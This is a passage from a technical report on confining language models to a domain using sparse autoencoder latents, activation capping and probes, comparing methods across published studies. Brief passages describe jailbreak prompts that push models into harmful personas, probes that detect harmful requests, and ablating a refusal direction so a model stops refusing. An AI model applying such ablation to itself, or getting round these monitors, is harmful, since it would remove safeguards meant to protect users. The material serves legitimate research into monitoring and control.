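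Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with prompts that push the model into a harmful character. The best settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the models in the study, so a 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 36%. The researchers chose these settings using the same measures, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

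The cap was the 25th percentile of projections in a sample that mixed normal and role-playing responses. Lu and colleagues say that this is close to the average for the model's normal behaviour. The 25th percentile is oddly low for behaviour at the top of the axis, unless they counted percentiles from the top. If the cap is at that average, it also adjusts roughly half of normal responses, apparently with little harm.

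The same cap may not suit customers who speak different languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English did not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. An airline that serves customers in several languages would have to check the cap in each language.

Capping also enforces a much looser limit than a domain or a policy. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, practical questions and well-defined tasks kept the model at the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved it away. A question about deducting a work trip from income tax is practical, so a capped model would answer it.

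### Why confinement is harder than detection

A detector only reads the activation, so a mistake gives the operator one wrong verdict but leaves the model's computation unchanged. An intervention changes the input to every later layer, and those layers were not trained on activations like the altered ones.

Losses can build up from layer to layer. Suppose an operator filters all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and each filter preserves 95% of what the task needs. If the losses compound, only 0.95²⁶, or about 26%, remains. In a real model, later layers might reduce the damage or make it worse, but high fidelity at one layer is weak evidence of high fidelity across the whole model.

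Filtering a single layer avoids this but gives weaker control. Later layers also store knowledge, so if "trip", "receipt" and "deduct" pass the filter, those layers may still retrieve the facts about tax. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem even when capping only one direction, and had to cap it at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama to get the best results.

Errors also build up over tokens, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input and it continues from its own mistakes. If an altered model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each token, about 39% of 500-token replies will contain at least one. Multiple-choice tests like MMLU miss most failures of this kind, such as the incoherent text that followed steering with the Safety Polytope, because the model only has to pick a letter.

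Even with a perfect filter, an allowed set approves latents one at a time, while behaviour depends on which latents occur together. With 1,000 allowed latents and 20 active on a token, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible combinations, and no sample of airline messages covers more than a tiny fraction of them. An assistant that handles reimbursement claims needs latents for hotels, dates, prices and receipts. It needs the same latents to write a fake hotel receipt for a customer who never stayed there.

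A score for unusual combinations of latents, such as Shaheen and Mendelson's transition score, might flag the fake receipt, but the operator couldn't learn from it which activation to substitute. A forbidden refund would be even harder to catch, because the assistant may grant it with the same combinations of latents as a refund that the fare rules allow.

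## Do sparse dictionaries beat simpler methods?

Sparse dictionaries rarely beat simpler methods when someone can name a concept and collect labelled examples of it. In the main comparisons, a basic classifier on the raw activations detects the concept at least as well as SAE latents do, and a written instruction steers a model better. Dictionaries have a stronger case when nobody knows yet which concepts matter. Most of the evidence comes from Gemma 2 models.

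### The rivals

A linear probe scores an activation with a weighted sum of its entries, where the weights are fitted. *Difference in means* needs no fitting, since its direction is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. A *sparse probe* is a linear probe on a few chosen latents.

```
linear probe           s(x) = w·x + b                     w, b fitted to labels
difference in means    s(x) = (μ₁ − μ₀)·x                 μ₁, μ₀ = means with and without the concept
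sparse probe           s(x) = Σ_{i in S} w_i z_i(x) + b   S = the k chosen latents
```

The remaining alternative to sparse dictionaries is prompting. One can detect a concept by asking a language model whether the text contains it, and steer a model by telling it what to write about.

A dictionary could help most when labels are scarce. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe can almost always separate 20 activations perfectly, even with random labels. A probe restricted to 16 latents has far fewer ways to fit the labels by chance, but the labels must be good enough to identify the right 16 out of many thousands.

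A sparse probe could also help when the data change. Suppose every tax message in a training sample is a question and every baggage message is a statement. An ordinary probe will partly learn to detect question marks, and may miss a tax message phrased as a statement. A sparse probe that relies on a tax latent would not have this problem. If it used a question-mark latent instead, an operator could read the label and remove that latent from the probe.

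The disadvantage is that the latents usually contain less information than the activation they come from. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest this is one reason SAEs do poorly at detecting known concepts. A sparse probe also does badly if the dictionary spreads the concept over more latents than the probe can use.

### Sparse probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested sparse probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Each sparse probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

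They tested whether having sparse probes available helps a researcher. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (the usual way to fit a linear probe) and a small neural network, and then with those five plus sparse probes.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because the method that wins on validation data is sometimes only lucky there. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder:

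| Difficulty | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain from sparse probes |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | Sparse probes no better on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated, altered or harder text | Sparse probes often worse than logistic regression |

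In one task with shifted data, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 when the test sentences were in French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. This fault matters for a domain boundary because an airline that used a similar latent to block income tax questions would let French ones through.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether irrelevant latents caused the drop instead. They had a language model rank each probe's latents by the relevance of their labels and kept only the most relevant. On two of the three tasks they tried, AUROC rose by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen on the shifted data. Pruning therefore helped a little, but it could not fix latents that failed to detect the concept in its new form.

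These probes used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each latent's maximum over all tokens. On 60 of the tasks, this change raised the sparse probes' share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a learned weighted average over the tokens, the sparse probes' share fell to 8.7%.

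A single latent did better than logistic regression in one case where some of the labels were wrong. The latent, from a million-latent dictionary, fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset marks as correct. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. On those disputed sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, probably because logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels. On the full set, the two were about equally accurate.

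### Harmful requests in a new disguise

In a 2025 LessWrong post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse probes would work better on unfamiliar data. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's safeguards). They then tested the probes on about 3,900 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data.

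The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts, and no single latent matched it. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training, but lost more accuracy on the new ones than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The original dictionaries had not been trained on real chats, so the team trained them further on chat text. This improved the sparse probes but did not close the gap with the linear probe.

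The comparison may still understate what the dictionary contributed. While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before the final tests, which presumably helped the linear probe too. They think they might have found the flaws without an SAE, given more time.

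After this project, the team moved away from research on improving SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads it, said in the comments that accumulated evidence, rather than any single experiment, had changed his mind. Several attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks, including probing and unlearning, had failed. Faults such as absorption, missing features and low sensitivity kept appearing. The few successes seemed contrived or were about discovery, and Nanda argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs work as well as people had hoped. He would have been satisfied with a result slightly below the linear probe's, but he took the large gap as a sign that the dictionary had not found the right concepts.

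Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing is a poor test of a dictionary because it tests whether simple classifiers generalise well. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into meaningful parts, a classifier restricted to a few of those parts might not generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use.

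That is close to how an operator would build an allowed set. Marks also expects interpretability to be most useful in this situation, because people can sometimes recognise an unwanted cue without having examples that separate it from the intended one. One example is a dataset of professors' and nurses' biographies in which gender and profession always coincide. But deleting gendered words worked well even in that case, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought.

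### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods at detection and steering, using 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each, GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that contained the concept, and harder negative passages that used a related word in a different sense. Methods that needed training had 144 labelled examples per concept.

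For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. These are averages over two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
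| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

An operator who picks latents by reading their labels should expect a score of about 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the score to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained a suitable latent under another label. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. But an operator with enough labelled examples to find the better latent could also fit a linear probe, which did slightly better.

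A classifier that used only word counts, and nothing from inside the model, did about as well as the best-chosen latent. Many of the synthetic passages evidently reveal the concept through their vocabulary. Real messages may not, so this test may be a poor guide to performance on them.

The linear probe was among the best at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering. One likely reason is that the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best direction for adding it. For example, suppose an activation's first entry is the concept's strength plus some noise, and its second entry is the same noise. A probe with w = (1, −1) cancels the noise and reads the concept perfectly. But the concept lies along (1, 0), which is the direction difference in means finds. Adding w would also change the second entry, which doesn't depend on the concept.

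### Choosing latents that steer well

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that these results were unfair to SAEs because the latents had poor labels. They relabelled latents using Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

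On Gemma 2 9B, the selected latents scored about as high on steering as the LoRA result from *AxBench* for several forums. Their score was roughly three times that of the original SAE method on this model and far above that of difference in means, but prompting still scored higher. Selecting latents without checking the model's output worked nearly as well, so for these latents, firing on the right posts predicted their effect well.

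The LoRA score is not directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen took it from the earlier benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also improved when they switched to Stack Exchange tags, which suggests that the new concepts were easier, so LoRA might have improved too. They also couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public dictionaries. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

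In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity, and compared average label scores with *AxBench* steering scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so in a random pair of these SAEs, the one with better labels also steers better about 65% of the time. The relation was strongest among dictionaries with about 50 active latents and disappeared among those with several hundred.

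They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on the 9B model. The dictionaries' label scores had almost no correlation with these gains (τ = −0.07).

Wang and colleagues measure percentage gains in steering scores, which doesn't support their conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. A dictionary whose steering score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200%, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 100% but steers better. The relevant test would compare label scores with steering scores after selection.

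Both selection methods pick the latents in a dictionary that steer well, then test them on whatever concepts those latents represent. An airline that wants to control talk about refunds needs the refund latent to work, even if latents for other subjects work better. These benchmarks also reward adding a concept to a reply, while confinement mostly means keeping subjects out.

### Finding concepts nobody named

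Peng and colleagues reconcile the disappointing results with continued interest in SAEs by distinguishing detection and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept, from discovery, where the researcher is looking for it. Discovery includes asking which properties of a headline predict clicks, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. Training a linear probe requires a labelled concept, whereas a dictionary provides thousands of candidates to sort through.

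An airline could use a dictionary this way before it draws any boundary. It could compare the latents that fire on conversations its staff had to correct with those that fire on the rest, and might learn that many of the corrected conversations concern visas. It could then label some visa questions and train an ordinary probe to detect them.

The advantage over simpler methods is still uncertain here too. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to discover a flaw in a dataset of human and machine-written text, which was that the machine-written passages more often ended in a full stop. But an ordinary linear probe they ran over general text was most active on punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. Marks adds that plain semantic search did well in an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden objective. However, these baselines came after the discovery, and a flaw is easier to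 find when one knows it exists.

### Which method suits which boundary?

If an operator has labelled examples from outside the domain, a linear probe on raw activations is a better first choice than a sparse dictionary. Researchers have compared the two fairly, using many tasks, well-tuned baselines and test data that differed from the training data. But each of those tasks concerns one named property, while out-of-domain inputs can be about any other subject. A probe trained to separate baggage questions from tax questions might accept a medical question, so the operator's out-of-domain examples should be as varied as possible.

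An operator who has only examples from inside the region can't fit a linear probe or take a difference in means, so SAE methods should be compared with distances and densities computed on the raw activations. Chen and colleagues' safety experiment comes closest to a fair test, and its best SAE method and a Gaussian mixture performed about equally well. We don't yet know whether SAEs do better for subject domains, because Shaheen and Mendelson's test without an SAE kept only the largest entries of the raw activations. A fair test would add two baselines that are easy to build. One is a language model that classifies each message using a description of the domain. The other is a linear probe trained to distinguish airline messages from general web text, which anyone can collect.

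Sparse dictionaries have their clearest advantage when an operator must show why a message was rejected, because their latents have names. This only helps if the names are right. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, one latent identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If a customer's question about Rome triggered that latent, the customer would get a baffling explanation even though the detection was correct.

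None of these comparisons measured whether such explanations help anyone. In a direct test, three groups of staff would review the same set of rejected messages, some rejected by mistake. One group would also see the labels of the latents responsible, another would also see a reason written by a language model, and the third would see only the messages. The test would count how many of the mistakes each group catches.

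## Would another dictionary give the same region?

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer usually share only some of their latents, so the allowed sets built from them will differ. The two regions might still accept nearly the same messages, but there seems to be no published test of this on a language model.

The regions can differ because the dictionaries were trained differently or because fine-tuning or compression changed the model.

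### Larger dictionaries split and combine latents

A large dictionary may have several narrow latents where a small one has a single broad latent, which is called *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as plain characters, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If splitting were the only effect of a larger dictionary, an operator could replace each allowed latent with its parts and keep roughly the same region.

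Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that sparse autoencoders do not find a *canonical* set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A unit is atomic if it has no smaller parts. They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents.

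To test whether a dictionary was complete, they used *stitching*, which inserts a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds something that the small dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the small dictionary already represented the same thing, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by direction. A latent counted as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the small dictionary was below 0.7. The other latents replaced their counterparts in the small dictionary.

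The smaller dictionaries that Leask and colleagues tested were incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new compared with the smallest. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fired, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice the larger dictionary's rise of 0.29. Leask and colleagues also moved in stages from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding new latents and then swapping the rest, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

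*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether latents are atomic by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each of the 49,152 directions in the original dictionary. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the labels of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the latent's own label out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

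The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so those parts don't fully account for the "Einstein" latent, and the model may well have a separate feature for him. Still, the result shows that many latents in a large dictionary partly consist of things that a smaller dictionary represents separately.

The sparsity constraint encourages latents that represent combinations of features. Leask and colleagues give the example of objects with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every object with two latents active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, can do so with only one active.

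The same choice can change an airline's region. Suppose customers ask for a refund, a change or an explanation, and each request concerns a ticket, a bag or a seat. The sample contains eight of the nine combinations, because nobody asked for a refund of a seat fee:

| Dictionary | Latents | Allowed after the sample | Request for a seat refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6, one for each request and each item | All 6 | Accepted |
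| Large | 9, one for each combination | 8 | Rejected |

The large dictionary causes a false alarm if seat refunds are ordinary business, and the small one fails to flag the request if the assistant is not supposed to handle them. The model's activations are identical for both dictionaries, so the different results come entirely from dictionary size.

### Two random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries that differed only in random seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a unique counterpart in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

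By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap was lower in larger dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and higher after longer training.

Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had a label score of 0.865, but its similarity to its counterpart in the other dictionary was only about 0.10. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same latent.

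Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same random seed. Two of these dictionaries may therefore agree more than independently trained ones would.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent's direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because only the decoder directions had to match.

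The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

A strict allowed set is an exception, because a single forbidden latent is enough to reject a message. There were about 1,600 unstable latents, and each fired on about 0.18% of tokens, so roughly three fire on an average token. Those that fire in the in-domain sample are in the allowed set, but any of the rest can cause a message to be rejected that would pass with another seed.

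In some models, the most influential latents are less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

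The cause is a handful of extremely large activation values, which put at least 93% of the variance in these models along one direction. A TopK dictionary can rebuild that direction in many ways. For example, (1, 0) is exactly the sum of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at a strength of 0.625. It is also exactly the sum of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at a strength of about 0.83. Training with different seeds produces different pairs. If one member of a pair is zeroed, nothing cancels the other's second entry, which lies at right angles to the dominant direction. In four of the models, removing only that part of each latent reproduced at least 88% of the average damage.

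An operator who chooses latents by their causal effects could therefore select artefacts of one training run. The problem did not occur in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents were shared, so it matters less for the detectors that use those models. In the affected models, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output, which raised the share of the top 50 in common from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

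### The training text

A dictionary's training text also affects whether it has a latent for what an operator cares about. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this with the *refusal direction*, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. They trained two dictionaries for the small model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one on the Pile (a large, general text collection) and one on LMSYS-Chat-1M (a collection of chatbot conversations). The training was otherwise the same.

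A single latent from the chat dictionary approximated the refusal direction about as well as 32 latents from the Pile dictionary. The chat dictionary's two most relevant latents fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the Pile dictionary's top latents fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Removing the best chat latent's direction from the model prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

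This difference barely shows up in ordinary measures of quality. On chats, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance and the Pile dictionary 75%. An operator who compared only these figures would not learn that the Pile dictionary spreads refusal over dozens of latents, many of which probably respond to other things too.

The text used to train the dictionary mattered more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary for each combination, so chance may account for some of the differences.

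### Measuring and raising consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that instability is not inevitable and that researchers should measure it routinely. They propose the average similarity between paired directions:

```
PW-MCC = (1/m) Σ_i |cos(u_i, u'_π(i))|
```

Here u_i is a direction in one dictionary, u' is a direction in the other, and π is the one-to-one pairing that maximizes the sum. A value of 1 means the dictionaries have the same directions, apart from order and sign. Two TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80.

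The average of 0.80 conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it seems to, because it can include many poor matches. About one pair in six had a similarity below 0.58. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries, did not require the encoders to match, and reported the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Their measure counts opposite directions as a perfect match, although a latent whose value is never negative cannot replace one that points the opposite way.

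Latents that fired often were much more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequent and 0.51 for the rarest. This is a problem for an allowed set, which relies on rare latents to reject unusual messages. The similarity measure also tracks meaning. A language model rated the agreement between labels at 8.3 out of 10 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar.

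Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for TopK dictionaries. If each activation is a sum of exactly k directions, and no two such sums coincide, then enough suitable examples determine the dictionary up to order and scale. The theorem they cite uses k·C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, that is more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, so the evidence for TopK in practice has to come from experiments.

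The experiments disagree. TopK was among the most consistent types in Song and colleagues' tests, but Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries had more overlap. So did Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2:

| Type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several sparsity levels at once) | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
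| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

In this table, the more stable dictionaries have worse reconstruction. ReLU's stability probably comes from its penalty on the latents' values. A single latent along (1, 0) needs a total value of 1, whereas the two pairs in the earlier example need 1.25 and 1.67, so the penalty is lowest for the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty of this kind to a TopK dictionary for GPT-2, sharing among the 50 most important latents rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

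Longer training helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Another approach is to give the latents a fixed order, which gives different runs less freedom to arrange them. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) reports that this improved consistency on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M compared with Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

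Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. An operator could use it to build a region and be fairly sure that the latents didn't depend on one random seed. But the least reproducible latents also tend to be rare, so pooling may discard some that would have detected an unusual forbidden subject.

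Reproducibility also helps check whether a dictionary reflects what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues found that latents from models with random weights can have high label scores. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed.

### When the model changes

Whether an airline can keep its old dictionary after fine-tuning its assistant seems to depend on how far the activations move. A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, applied dictionaries for two base models to fine-tuned versions of those models. Mistral-7B's activations hardly changed after fine-tuning on mathematics, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, and the dictionary still worked reasonably well. For a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on Python code,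 the similarity was 0.67 and the dictionary did much worse. The Gemma version had also been trained earlier as a chat model, which gave its activations more opportunity to drift.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained on the base version of Dream-7B worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as a dictionary trained on the instruction-tuned version itself, except at the deepest layer tested. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

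Good reconstruction after fine-tuning does not guarantee that the region still works. Fine-tuning could make an existing latent fire on new kinds of message without adding any new direction. The dictionary would then reconstruct the activations as well as before, but the allowed set would be out of date. The operator can fix this with little effort by rebuilding the allowed set with the new model.

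Compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and pruning, which deletes some of them, raise a similar problem. Either one adds some error δ to an activation, which changes latent j's encoder output by w_j·δ and switches the latent on if its output crosses the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a forbidden latent's output is usually 0.3 below its threshold and that compression shifts it by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The latent then fires on about 1 token in 740. In the earlier false-alarm example, 1 in 100,000 was already too many. A strict gate might therefore reject nearly everything from a compressed model that gives much the same answers as the original, so an operator should measure the false-alarm rate again after compression or pruning.

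### Different latents, the same decisions

Two dictionaries can disagree about latents and still accept the same messages. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a strict allowed-set region depends only on the boundaries of the forbidden latents. The allowed latents can therefore split or combine freely without affecting it. The forbidden latents can differ as well, provided that each dictionary has at least one that fires on every message to be rejected:

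| Message about | Active latent, first dictionary | Active latent, second dictionary | Decision in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitcase | Baggage | Checked bags | Accept |
| Income tax | Tax | Income tax | Reject |
| VAT | Tax | VAT | Reject |

Two nearly identical dictionaries can also give different regions. If they share 999 of their 1,000 forbidden latents, and the remaining one in the first dictionary fires on questions about travel insurance, the two regions will differ on those questions. Even latents with similar directions can fire on different inputs, because the encoder determines when each one fires. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that latent values often vary between runs even where the dictionaries look relatively stable.

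Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. In an artificial example, 20 features lay in a plane within a 32-dimensional space. The individual latents for these features reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. This suggests that a span could be more reproducible than a list of latents. In GPT-2, though, the unstable latents had an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole space, so a region defined by their span would exclude little, which was already the weakness of the span test.

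The closest experiment to a comparison of regions used image models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed one latent from an image encoder's activations and measured how the output changed. Li then removed the latent's closest match in a dictionary trained from another seed and compared the two changes. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary with random directions.

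Li also gives a formula for how much two latents' contributions differ at the layer where they act:

```
error = 1 + r² − 2·r·c·ρ
```

Here c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the similarity of the latents' values across tokens, and r is the relative size of those values. If c and ρ are both 0.9 and r is 1, the error is 0.38, above Li's limit of 0.25. So two latents can be similar on both measures without being interchangeable. A region combines thousands of latents, so the differences between matched latents could partly cancel or add up, and Li's results for single latents don't show which happens.

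### Comparing the decisions directly

The direct test is to build the region from several dictionaries and compare their verdicts on the same texts:

1. Train several dictionaries on the same layer, changing only the seed. Later rounds can change the size, the architecture or the training text, one at a time.
2. Fit a region in each dictionary to the same in-domain sample, and set the thresholds so that every region wrongly rejects the same share of a separate in-domain sample.
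3. Run all the regions on the same new texts, including in-domain messages, obviously unrelated ones and many borderline cases.
4. Count how often the verdicts differ, and look at which texts cause the differences.

Raw agreement is misleading when most messages pass. Two gates that each reject a random 10% of messages agree 82% of the time. If two gates with the same rejection rate agree 95% of the time, each passes a quarter of the messages that the other rejects. The researchers should therefore report agreement on rejected messages separately.

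The test also needs a control, because a region changes somewhat with the in-domain sample even if the dictionary stays the same. Refitting one dictionary's region to a second sample shows how much disagreement comes from sampling, and only disagreement beyond that is due to the dictionary. A Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations would be a good comparison, since it has no random seed and so always gives the same region for the same sample.

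Nobody appears to have published a test of whether different dictionaries give the same region for a language model's domain or policy. Shaheen and Mendelson, for example, used one ready-made dictionary per layer, so their results don't show whether a dictionary trained from another seed would have accepted the same news stories. Dictionaries would probably agree on obviously unrelated text, which activates many unfamiliar latents, and differ most on borderline messages, where one or two rare latents decide the outcome. An operator with several dictionaries could send the messages they disagree on to a member of staff.

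## Is there a true feature basis?

Two dictionaries that disagree might both be imperfect copies of one true list of features, or there might be no such list. Researchers have good evidence that language models represent many concepts as directions, but much weaker evidence that one list of directions accounts for everything in an activation, and some results suggest that it doesn't.

An SAE dictionary is not strictly a basis, because it can describe the same activation in many ways. In the planar example, with A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), the activation (1, 0) is A at strength 1, but it is also A at strength 2 plus B and C at strength 1 each. Sparsity is supposed to single out the description with the fewest active latents, which here is A alone, but the model need not use that description.

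### Four separate claims

Someone who says that SAEs find a model's features may mean any of these:

1. Models represent concepts as directions.
2. Each activation is the sum of a few of these directions, apart from some noise.
3. Later layers compute with these directions.
4. One list of directions is complete, and no direction on it has smaller parts.

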